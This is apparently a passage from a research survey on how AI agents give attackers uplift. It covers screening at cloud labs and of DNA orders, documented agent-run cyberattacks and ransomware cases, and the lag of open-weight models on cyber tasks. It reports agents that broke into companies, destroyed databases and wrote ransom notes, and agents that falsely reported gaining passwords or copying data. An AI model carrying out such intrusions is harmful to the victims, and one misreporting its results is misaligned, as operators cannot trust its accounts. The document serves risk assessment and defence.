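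The main objection is that a laboratory for hire can check who the customer is and what they want done. *Safe-SDL* (2026) reports that platforms such as Emerald Cloud Lab authenticate users and compare commands with a list of authorised experiments. In Smith and colleagues' project, the checking software confined GPT-5 to mixtures within set limits. A laboratory may therefore accept only a few of the instructions an agent can send.

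Researchers have proposed further checks. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* points to a proposed industry consortium that would screen customers, modelled on how synthetic gene companies regulate themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends checking the customer and the requested DNA, and comparing related orders. The Belfer Center at Harvard wants all but the shortest DNA orders screened, with mandatory reports when a customer fails the check. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also proposes limiting purchases by AI systems and requiring human approval for high-risk experiments. These are mostly recommendations, so they don't show that an attacker would meet such checks everywhere today.

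The number of cloud labs matters because a small industry is easier to supervise. The post *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that some warnings have exaggerated how many exist. One can take the risk seriously and still think that few laboratories would accept an unknown customer's order.

An attacker could avoid outside laboratories by owning the equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* identifies desktop DNA machines as a gap because no supplier has to see the request. It calls for tamper-resistant screening inside the machines. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if requests can go to unregulated equipment elsewhere.

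Hiring a laboratory service saves an attacker skill and labour but exposes them to checks. Owning the equipment reduces that exposure but brings back much of the physical work, because the attacker has to supply and maintain the machines and do the steps they can't do. Automation would remove the barrier most completely for someone who could avoid both the checks and the physical work, such as a group with its own well-equipped robotic laboratory. Few attackers have one, and those who do probably already employ skilled scientists, so AI would mainly give them throughput uplift.

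### The steps that stay difficult

Even without any checks, biological work fails in ways that software doesn't. A program usually does the same thing each time it runs on the same machine, but living cells vary and stray microbes can ruin a batch. *Safe-SDL* proposes several layers of protection against contamination in autonomous laboratories, including mandatory cleaning between operations and self-cleaning robots. A beginner who can't tell healthy cells from contaminated ones would need either such a system or the ability to describe the problem to an AI.

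Results may also fail to carry over from one set-up to another. In Smith and colleagues' project, the cheapest mixture produced about ten times as much protein in small tubes as the same volume did in the plates the robots normally used. The researchers attribute such gaps mainly to differences in oxygen supply. When they tried one of their leading mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced enough for a standard test to detect in only six cases. Because changing the container can make a tenfold difference, success on a robot's plate is limited evidence that someone could produce a useful quantity.

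In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed the central tasks, whether or not they had AI, which also supports the view that physical steps remain a serious barrier. But participants could only get advice from the AI and had no agent to run a robot for them, so the trial can't show how a beginner would do with an automated laboratory.

The evidence for the barrier is therefore strongest for a lone beginner with ordinary equipment, while the evidence that automation removes it comes from companies with expert staff working on harmless materials. None of the published projects comes close to OpenAI's Critical biology threshold, which includes a model completing the whole cycle of making a threat without human intervention.

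### Digital intrusions with physical effects

An attacker doesn't need to build or hire equipment if the victim already has it. Stuxnet, for example, damaged only machinery that the owners had supplied themselves. In such attacks, the agent's tools may reach a physical target through the computers that control it.

Automated laboratories create more targets like this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that an intruder who controls a laboratory's software could subtly change temperatures or concentrations, which might damage equipment or invalidate years of research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* says automated facilities may also attract spies. A laboratory that checks its customers carefully still needs good computer security, or an intruder could pose as a customer and send instructions.

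Mixed attacks have properties from both columns of the table. Breaking into the office network is a digital task, in which the intruder gets quick feedback and loses little from a failed attempt. Once the intruder reaches the machinery, a failed attempt might shut it down and bring an engineer to look at it. The effect may take hours or weeks to appear, and the same commands may not work at another site with different equipment. But staff may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, which could give the attacker more time than a ransom note would.

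The best evidence about agents so far is Claude Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial range. A simulation is better evidence about whether an agent can reach the controls than about what real machinery would do. Physical protection can still work after an intruder has taken over the software. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends independent safety interlocks, such as a switch that cuts the power when a machine gets too hot, regardless of the software's commands.

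## What have agents done in recorded attacks?

Agents have done most of the technical work in several recorded cyberattacks. They have broken into company networks and websites, stolen data and, in one case, destroyed a victim's databases. People set the goals, chose the targets or the kind of target, and supplied the servers and accounts. In the earlier cases, people also approved the important steps. By October 2026, one attacker had sent agents against more than 1,200 websites using an instruction of fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

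Outsiders can check only some of what has been reported about these attacks. Most of the accounts come from companies that sell AI or security products, and much of the best evidence exists only because attackers were careless.

### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic assigns a GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number to the people it catches misusing its models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes GTG-2002, a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

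The agent searched for vulnerable systems, helped during live break-ins, wrote malicious software and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal set the aim, gave the agent a file of preferred methods and target priorities, and kept directing the work.

Anthropic called the AI a "technical consultant and active operator", so this campaign involved both information uplift and execution uplift. It's hard to tell how much there was of each, because Anthropic published simulated examples of the notes and logs, not the originals, and reported ransom demands but no payments.

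In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign by GTG-1002, a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, often on several targets at once.

People picked the targets and approved when to move from reconnaissance to attack, when to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the operator's shortest times match the agent's shortest times, and the longest match the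 longest, the operator's share of their combined time was about 3% to 5%.

The 80% to 90% estimate is less precise than it looks, because Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. An agent might make hundreds of requests to do what a person would do with a few commands, so its share of the activity could be larger than the share of human labour it saved.

The agent also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

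Some independent researchers doubted that agents at the time could do what Anthropic described. Critics also argued that a few successes among dozens of targets were weak evidence of a dangerous new capability, and that Anthropic had published too little for others to evaluate its claims. The report names no victims and gives no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder.

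Newer models have taken over whole simulated networks, which weakens the first objection but doesn't show what the models of September 2025 could do. The success rate is a poor measure of danger here, since a spy may need to get into only one ministry. The lack of detail is still a good reason for caution, although Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators of compromise for several groups.

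### The view in February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. According to TechInformed, it also identified no reports of attacks that were fully autonomous from start to finish. In research, agents had issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation and failed to recover from simple errors without help. GTG-1002 fits this conclusion, because people approved its main steps and had to check the agent's findings.

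Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from the same month, gave a more cautious account of what attackers were doing. Three months after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, Google had seen growing interest in agents but no evidence of autonomous agents in real attacks, and no state-backed group gaining a breakthrough capability from AI. The two companies may have differed partly because each knows most about misuse of its own models.

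Much of the activity Google Threat Intelligence Group observed was information uplift. One China-based group used Gemini several days a week to troubleshoot its code and do research for intrusions. Another had Gemini plan tests against specific American targets and, in one case, was trying out agent software.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides a broader sample than individual cases, which don't show how common execution is. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

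Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, usually malware, while only 6.5% used it for *lateral movement*, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Although 80% of the people in the study misused Claude Code, an agent that can take actions itself, they mostly used it to write programs.

The catalogue records techniques but not who performed them, so the study can't fully separate information uplift from execution uplift. The catalogue also has no entry for an AI that chooses its next move or runs several stages of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for this behavior.

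They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The chance of completing an attack chain, by contrast, comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step. Suppose each part of the risk score is worth up to 10 points, and someone with obvious criminal intent (8) has used the model to build working malware (9) but has no known victim (0). Adding gives 17 out of 30, so the account still registers as a risk before anyone is hurt, whereas multiplying would give zero.

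The disadvantage is that the score measures how much a case should worry defenders and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A score twice as high therefore doesn't mean twice the expected damage.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Over the same period, tool development became 12% less common and searching a victim's network for accounts became 8.9% more common. Both changes fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in scores. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and it isn't clear how those compare with the other accounts Anthropic banned.

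The people who used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, which gives such techniques a high risk weight. GTG-1002, a more useful example, scored the maximum of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. According to Guru and colleagues, it stood out because its agent chained the techniques together and carried them out.

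### A beginner and 14 companies

In June 2026, the research group OALABS reported that a low-skilled attacker had breached at least 14 companies with Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex (Help Net Security, *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*). The attacker had copied the agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to the researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions.

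Many of the attacker's instructions were as vague as "recon this". The agents, mainly Claude, examined each target, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and took data. After each success, Claude wrote a report explaining how it had got in and estimating what the stolen data was worth. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money.

These full records of the prompts and the agents' actions are better evidence of how much work the AI did than an outside estimate. They also support the claim of capability uplift, since the researchers concluded that the agent did technical work the attacker seemed unable to do himself. The attacker also asked Claude to edit a résumé with his full name on it, which suggests a lack of skill more strongly than his lazy prompts do, since skilled people can write lazy prompts too.

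### JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent broke into one server, collected passwords and keys, and then attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note.

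Speed is Clark's best evidence that no person was typing. When the agent couldn't log in to an administrator account it had created, it issued a working fix 31 seconds later and got in 11 seconds after that. It also sent more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short period, many with comments explaining each step's purpose, which people rarely write in code they will use once.

The attack did damage, but its operator could not easily have profited from it. The agent displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. It claimed to have copied the databases before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note works, but it also appears as an example in programmers' documentation. Clark couldn't tell whether the operator supplied it or the agent reproduced it from its training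 data.

Some news coverage claimed that the attack involved no human oversight. Clark corrected this in a later interview, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. A person had set up the operation, pointed it at its target and provided the infrastructure. Financial Express adds that the database password came from an earlier, unrelated break-in and that someone gave it to the agent. Clark's original report had said the password's origin was unknown.

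Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* quotes an analyst's complaint that second-hand reports focused on the model and overlooked the operator. The security firm Brandefense points out that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed the incident. Clark also mentions planted text and a "jail" on the first server, which suggests that the server was a decoy for studying attackers. If so, the break-in there is weak evidence of how the agent would perform against an ordinary company's defences, although the database server appears to have belonged to a real victim.

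JadePuffer is therefore good evidence that an agent can carry out and repair a destructive attack without step-by-step direction, but it isn't an example of an AI deciding to extort somebody.

### Anthropic's cases from September 2026

The most notable cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 show several ways of dividing the work:

- **GTG-20006**, a Russian espionage actor, automated much of its operation, from phishing to data theft. The operator mainly stepped in to adjust the automated workflows. In one intrusion, the actor took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.
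- **An affiliate of ShinyHunters**, a criminal collective known for data theft, copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which can let someone into an account without its password. They covered more than 40 companies, and the copying took about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
- **GTG-10007**, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, kept agents searching for software flaws while its members were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. The operators took part mainly in development and once there was a way into a network.
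- **GTG-50029**, a lone French-speaking activist, stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

The target counts may overstate the number of victims. Anthropic's count for the Russian campaign covers every organisation that appeared in the actor's planning, reconnaissance or live operations, so some may never have been breached. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* nevertheless describes the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations.

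A July 2026 Microsoft report gives the Russian case some outside support. It covers a method of theft that the actor used against hotel guests. This makes the campaign more credible, but the claim about how much of the work AI did still rests on Anthropic's assessment.

### One short instruction, 1,200 websites

The best-supported case of agents working with little supervision comes from NorForge, a cybersecurity company. In October 2026, Reuters reported that NorForge researcher Snorre Fagerland had watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents attack online shops and other commercial sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source platform for AI problem-solving, and appeared to use DeepSeek's models and Claude Code.

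The hacker chose the kind of target and outlined some preferred tactics. In about two weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100, a success rate of roughly 8%. Fagerland estimated that the models cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in. A break-in typically took around 23 hours. The agents must have worked on many sites at once, because 100 break-ins in a row would have taken about 2,300 hours, and two weeks has only 336.

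In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's public application. They then searched for related systems and found a control panel with a subtle flaw. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland had previously assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision.

Reuters identified victims by reviewing the hacker's activity, which is more checking than most of these cases have had. The equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and the engine manufacturer Cummins said it was investigating. Most of the other listed victims haven't confirmed anything. The total may be too high if it depends on what the agents recorded, since GTG-1002's agent had claimed successes it didn't have.

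Breaching a website also gives an attacker less than breaching a company's internal network. SharkNinja said that its affected site held only product support information, and Cummins said that an outside supplier ran its affected site. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, if any. The case is strong evidence that agents can break into many websites almost unaided, but much weaker evidence that they can take over well-defended companies.

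Fagerland found about two dozen copies of Cairn in malicious use. One of the other hackers stole a large set of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Reuters also mentions two earlier cases from the Israeli firm Gambit Security. In one, extortionists used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. In the other, a campaign driven by agents breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 card records.

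A design for an autonomous attack is weaker evidence of what agents can do than a recorded attack. In October, Symantec's researchers described an agent whose instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, Infosecurity Magazine reports. They captured the instructions with a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The decoy didn't run the attacker's tools, so the researchers learned what the operator wanted the agent to do but not whether it could do it.

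In November 2026, Google reported the first case it had observed of AI finding and exploiting software flaws without human intervention. According to Business Standard, Google found the AI system on an exposed server. The system's agents compared software from before and after security updates, identified the flaws that the updates had fixed, and attacked systems that might still have them. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

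The server also held scripts for exploring a network and keeping access to it, but their presence doesn't show that anyone used them. Business Standard gives no number of victims. It reports Google's view that such systems leave traces that make them easier to detect, and that exploits written by AI don't always work.

Within a year, Anthropic claimed the first large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention, Sysdig claimed the first ransomware attack run by an agent, and Google reported its first observation of fully automated discovery and exploitation. These claims overlap, and together they are stronger evidence of a trend than any one of them is of a sudden break.

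### What has changed since February

Fully autonomous attacks have now been reported, if an attack begins when an agent receives its target, so the earlier statement that nobody had reported one is out of date. JadePuffer's agent and the agents NorForge observed worked from break-in to result without known step-by-step help. But none of the recorded cases was fully autonomous if choosing victims and supplying servers count as parts of the attack.

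The claim that agents can't *reliably* complete long attacks is harder to judge. JadePuffer's agent repeatedly diagnosed and fixed the kinds of errors that had stopped agents in earlier research. The agents NorForge observed failed on more than 90% of sites, but some of those sites may have had no weakness to find, and others may still have been under attack when Fagerland counted.

The recorded attacks also used models less capable than the best ones. In the cyber cases Anthropic published in September 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos. These cases are therefore poor evidence of what attackers could do with the most capable systems without safeguards.

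### How the cases came to light

| Case | How outsiders learned of it | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, GTG-1002 and the September 2026 cases | Anthropic detected misuse of its own models | Anthropic |
| Breaches of 14 companies | The attacker left his agents and their logs on someone else's server | OALABS |
| JadePuffer | Sysdig recorded the agent's activity on the first server | Sysdig |
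| Attacks on 1,200 websites | The attacker left the agents' control platform exposed | NorForge and Reuters |
| Automated exploitation of software flaws | The attacker left a server exposed | Google |

An attacker who runs an openly downloadable model on their own equipment and secures it properly wouldn't appear in any of these rows. The record therefore misses some attacks and probably overrepresents careless attackers. If beginners make more mistakes, they will make up a larger share of known cases than of all attackers who use agents, and AI will seem to help beginners in particular.

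The largest count also comes from a server exposed by mistake. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes how researchers used the server to study an operation called Bissa scanner, which had made more than 900 successful exploits with help from Claude Code. That help may have involved much less than running the attack, so adding these victims to NorForge's could combine different levels of AI involvement.

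Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, collected and studied records of prompts that attackers had left on computers running AI tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the study found hackers of all skill levels using AI, mostly closed models, which developers don't release for download. The high share of closed models may partly reflect the method, because the records came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which normally run closed models.

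Failed attacks are also less likely to become public, since a company has little reason to announce that an agent tried and failed to break into its website. NorForge's case is unusual because it includes the failures. Without them, 100 breached companies would make the attacker look very reliable.

Those who report these attacks also have commercial interests. A security company can sell protection against the threat it describes, and an AI company that catches a spy shows that its model is capable and that the company is vigilant. But some of the most useful details could hurt those interests. Anthropic disclosed that criminals and spies had used its product successfully and that the product had fabricated results, and Clark corrected the more dramatic reading of his own discovery.

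## What limits attackers once AI supplies the skill?

If AI supplies the skill for an attack, the main limits on attackers are how many people want to carry it out and what they can get access to. In profit-seeking cybercrime, plenty of people want to attack, and AI agents can sometimes find access on their own. Mass-casualty attacks probably attract far fewer people, and AI can't supply the materials.

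The argument applies mainly to execution uplift, because an attacker who only gets advice still needs the skill to act on it. An attacker using an agent mostly has to supply a goal and whatever the agent can't get. Intent or access may then become the *binding constraint*, the one requirement currently limiting the attacker, so easing any other changes little.

### A thousand people who want to attack

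Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out a particular attack. Of these, 1% have the skill and 2% have the access, which here means everything else the attack requires. If skill and access are independent, the expected number of capable attackers is:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2

If AI raises the share with enough skill to 50%, the number with both skill and access rises to 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 10. That is 50 times as many as before, but further gains in skill can at most double the number, because only 20 people have access. Wider access could still multiply it by up to 50.

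These figures are invented, and skill and access are often not independent. The table shows how the results change if the two overlap more or less than they would by chance, assuming that AI gives the skill to about half of the people who lack it.

| Who has access | Capable attackers without AI | With AI raising skill to 50% | If everyone had the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and unskilled people equally often | 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
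| All ten skilled people and ten others | 10 | about 15 | 20 |
| Only unskilled people | 0 | about 10 | 20 |

The maximum is 20 in every row, but the gain from AI varies greatly. If the skilled people already have access, AI increases the number of attackers by only 50%.

The second row may be the most realistic for biology, because a laboratory job provides both training and equipment. In 2001, someone sent anthrax through the US mail, killing five people and infecting 17 others. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators concluded that the attacker knew how to prepare the spores and had access to sophisticated laboratory equipment.

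*Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses an idea from Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, that few of the people who know how to make a biological weapon want to use one, and few of those who want to use one know how to make it. AI could give the people with the intent the skills they lack. This is a good reason to worry about AI even though many scientists already have dangerous knowledge. But if scientists have access to laboratories because of their jobs, giving outsiders the same knowledge doesn't give them that access.

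### Four kinds of access

An attacker may need access to a capable model, a target, physical materials and a way of profiting.

Agents can sometimes get into a target without help, as they did with more than 100 of the 1,200 websites in the campaign that Reuters reported. AI then supplies access as well as skill, so the maximum of 20 in the example no longer holds. In other attacks, the attacker still has to find a password or an insider.

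Materials matter mostly for physical attacks, where a supplier can refuse an order. That barrier depends partly on governments. CSIS points out that the United States published a framework for screening DNA orders in 2023, but that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

Unlike someone who only wants to kill people, a thief also needs a buyer for stolen data, and an extortionist needs a victim who will pay. The low-skilled attacker who used AI agents to breach at least 14 companies left no evidence of having made any money.

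Access to a capable model is the only one of the four that AI developers control directly, and they control it only for models they keep on their own systems.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model, so its developer can't ban users or stop them from removing its safeguards. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, defenders have about six months before attackers can use similar abilities without restrictions.

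AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model with an older closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates.

The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking ability or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

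The 4-to-7-month range doesn't cover every result. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for hacking. So V4-Pro must have trailed the best models by more than seven months on that test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which supports the four-month figure. But the lag depends on the measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI estimated V4-Pro to be eight months behind in overall ability. AISI, by contrast, found a five-month lag on narrow cyber tasks.

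Even when the lag is short, the difference in ability can also be large if the best models improve suddenly. CAISI reports that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in the Chrome browser. It beat GLM-5.2, but leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

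Results for GLM-5.3, released in August, suggest that open-weight models have matched some of those gains. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3's lag at around four months. In longer simulated attacks, however, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, while the newer GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

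Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These estimates and the measured lag apply only to cyber, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. They don't show how soon open-weight models will match the best closed ones in biology.

### Stolen and resold access

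Attackers who can use someone else's account don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Google's findings on a market in which some criminals break into companies and others resell the stolen access to AI models.

One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models on a victim's account in under eight hours, running up a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night has had several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and cancelled the stolen keys. Its customers therefore can't rely on it for a long attack.

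Google also found that the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. The article calls the cost of capable AI the biggest problem for attackers who want to run sophisticated attacks. This suggests that access to models still limits some attackers, but it probably limits how many attacks they run more than whether they can attack, since the models used against the 1,200 websites cost only about $5,000.

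Stolen accounts also leave attackers exposed to the developer's monitoring. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects one China-linked group of avoiding this by running open-weight models inside cloud systems it has broken into. This would give the group the victim's computing power and a model that no developer is monitoring.

### How many people want to cause mass harm?

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of people who want to cause mass deaths, so nobody can replace the 1,000 in the example with a real figure. Researchers mostly reason from a few past attacks.

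In 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that the cult did this with limited expertise and that similar groups could do far more damage with AI. Aum is strong evidence that a group can intend to kill on a large scale, but it is a less convincing example of a group held back only by a lack of skill. It had money and trained scientists, yet it still failed in its attempts to make biological weapons.

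*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity, much as Murray and colleagues divide the yearly damage from cyberattacks. The paper judges that AI help with planning will probably raise both rates, partly because AI can adapt its guidance as a human accomplice would, while the attacker keeps the secrecy of working alone. It considers greater severity only a realistic possibility, because carrying out an attack remains difficult. These judgements cover the direction of change, not its size, and assume that attackers can get sufficiently capable AI.

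AI may also change how many people want to attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI could make people more willing to carry out certain attacks. It also predicted that attacks would become harder to trace, which might encourage people deterred by fear of being caught. In the example, a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 people with intent would double the number of capable attackers, whatever the level of skill.

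Tests of a model can't measure attackers' intentions. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) argue in *The PPOu Framework* that the likelihood of misuse depends on attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. They recommend asking whether a system could serve a harmful purpose, how well it would do so, and whether people actually use it that way. Only actual use gives direct evidence of intent.

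Guesses about attackers' intent can be badly wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recount that American government analysts in the 1980s worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide. Similarly, researchers might expect terrorists to ask a chatbot about new chemical weapons but find them using it to plan the time and place of an ordinary attack.

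The record of observed use is incomplete because attackers try to hide. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes biological misuse among its seven kinds of harm, which is some evidence of attempts. But people who misuse a model for biology don't necessarily want to kill large numbers of people, and one company's cases can't show how common that wish is.

### Why crime and mass killing differ

The number of people who want to commit crime for profit depends partly on what the crime costs and earns. If AI cuts the cost of a break-in from $5,000 to $50, attacks that would have lost money become profitable, and more people may want to carry them out. People who want to cause mass deaths aren't seeking profit, so lower costs probably change their number much less.

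Criminals can also buy what they lack. If the ten skilled people in the example have no access but can find partners among the 20 who do, they could form ten capable pairs without any AI. But a person planning a massacre can't easily advertise for a partner, because anyone who replies might go to the police. An AI system that replaces an accomplice may therefore give that person capability uplift, while a criminal who could already hire help gets mainly throughput uplift.

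Repeated failure also matters less in most crimes than in mass murder. The hacker who attacked the 1,200 websites could fail on most of them with little consequence. A failed attempt at mass murder may use up materials that took months to get, or lead to an arrest, so each attempt has to be more reliable. AI helps less with this if it only reduces the money or effort each attempt takes.

On the other hand, even a few mass-casualty attackers could be catastrophic. An increase from 0.2 capable attackers to 10 would be alarming for an attack that could kill thousands, though it would hardly matter for a fraud that thousands of people already commit.

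For digital crime, the main limit is likely to be finding weak targets or turning access into money. For mass-casualty attacks, it is likely to be getting materials or the small number of people who want to carry out an attack.

Some violent groups fit neither category well. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. It argues that the know-how spreading in such cases has so far been human skill, not AI knowledge. The cartels already had money, targets and a willingness to kill, so a new technique could spread quickly. A technique supplied by AI could also spread quickly among groups like these.

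### Do experts gain more than novices?

The main objection to this argument is that an attack takes several kinds of skill. An agent may supply the technical skill for a break-in while its user still has to choose a worthwhile target, recognise false results and stay hidden. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between two generations of OpenAI's models, and several recorded attackers gave themselves away through carelessness. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* likewise argues that people learn skills in conflict zones, such as evading countermeasures, that openly available AI can't teach them.

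Recent work on genome design shows why judging AI output takes expertise. CSIS describes a project in which AI models proposed thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers made nearly 300 of them and found 16 that worked, or about 5%. They needed specially adapted models, software to filter the proposals and extensive laboratory tests. A novice with the same list would have had little idea which genomes to make or whether they had worked.

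CSIS compares resources to the rungs of a ladder and each harmful outcome to a gate that the actor has to climb to. A higher gate means the outcome is harder for that actor to achieve, not that it would be worse. The same help from AI could take a state to the gate and leave a novice, who starts with fewer rungs, far below it. For example, AI can't give anyone enriched uranium, but it might help a state that already has nuclear scientists and civilian reactors. The ladder is slightly misleading here because it suggests that enough of one resource can make up for the lack of another, when no amount of knowledge can replace enriched uranium.

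Whether experts or novices gain more also depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference, and on how many of each there are. Suppose that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 2% and an expert's from 20% to 40%. The novice's chance rises by a factor of 20 while the expert's only doubles, but the expert gains 20 percentage points and the novice gains 1.9. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts each try once, the novices add an average of 19 successful attacks and the experts add 2. The experts would add slightly more harm than the novices if each expert attack did ten times as much damage as a novice attack.

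Evaluators often leave experts out of uplift studies. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill from part of their study of attack planning, arguing that existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. This is unconvincing when the study has a proper baseline, because existing ability raises scores both with and without AI and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. They also gave a better reason, which is that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a credible threat. But a study that excludes experts can't show whether they gain more than people with less skill.

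They also excluded people with no relevant technical education, who would face obstacles at every stage, from reading chemical names to working at the bench. Excluding them is reasonable for a model that only gives advice, but less so for an agent that can do some of those stages itself. CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, which would cover people at both ends of the range.

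## What should the comparison be when AI does the work?

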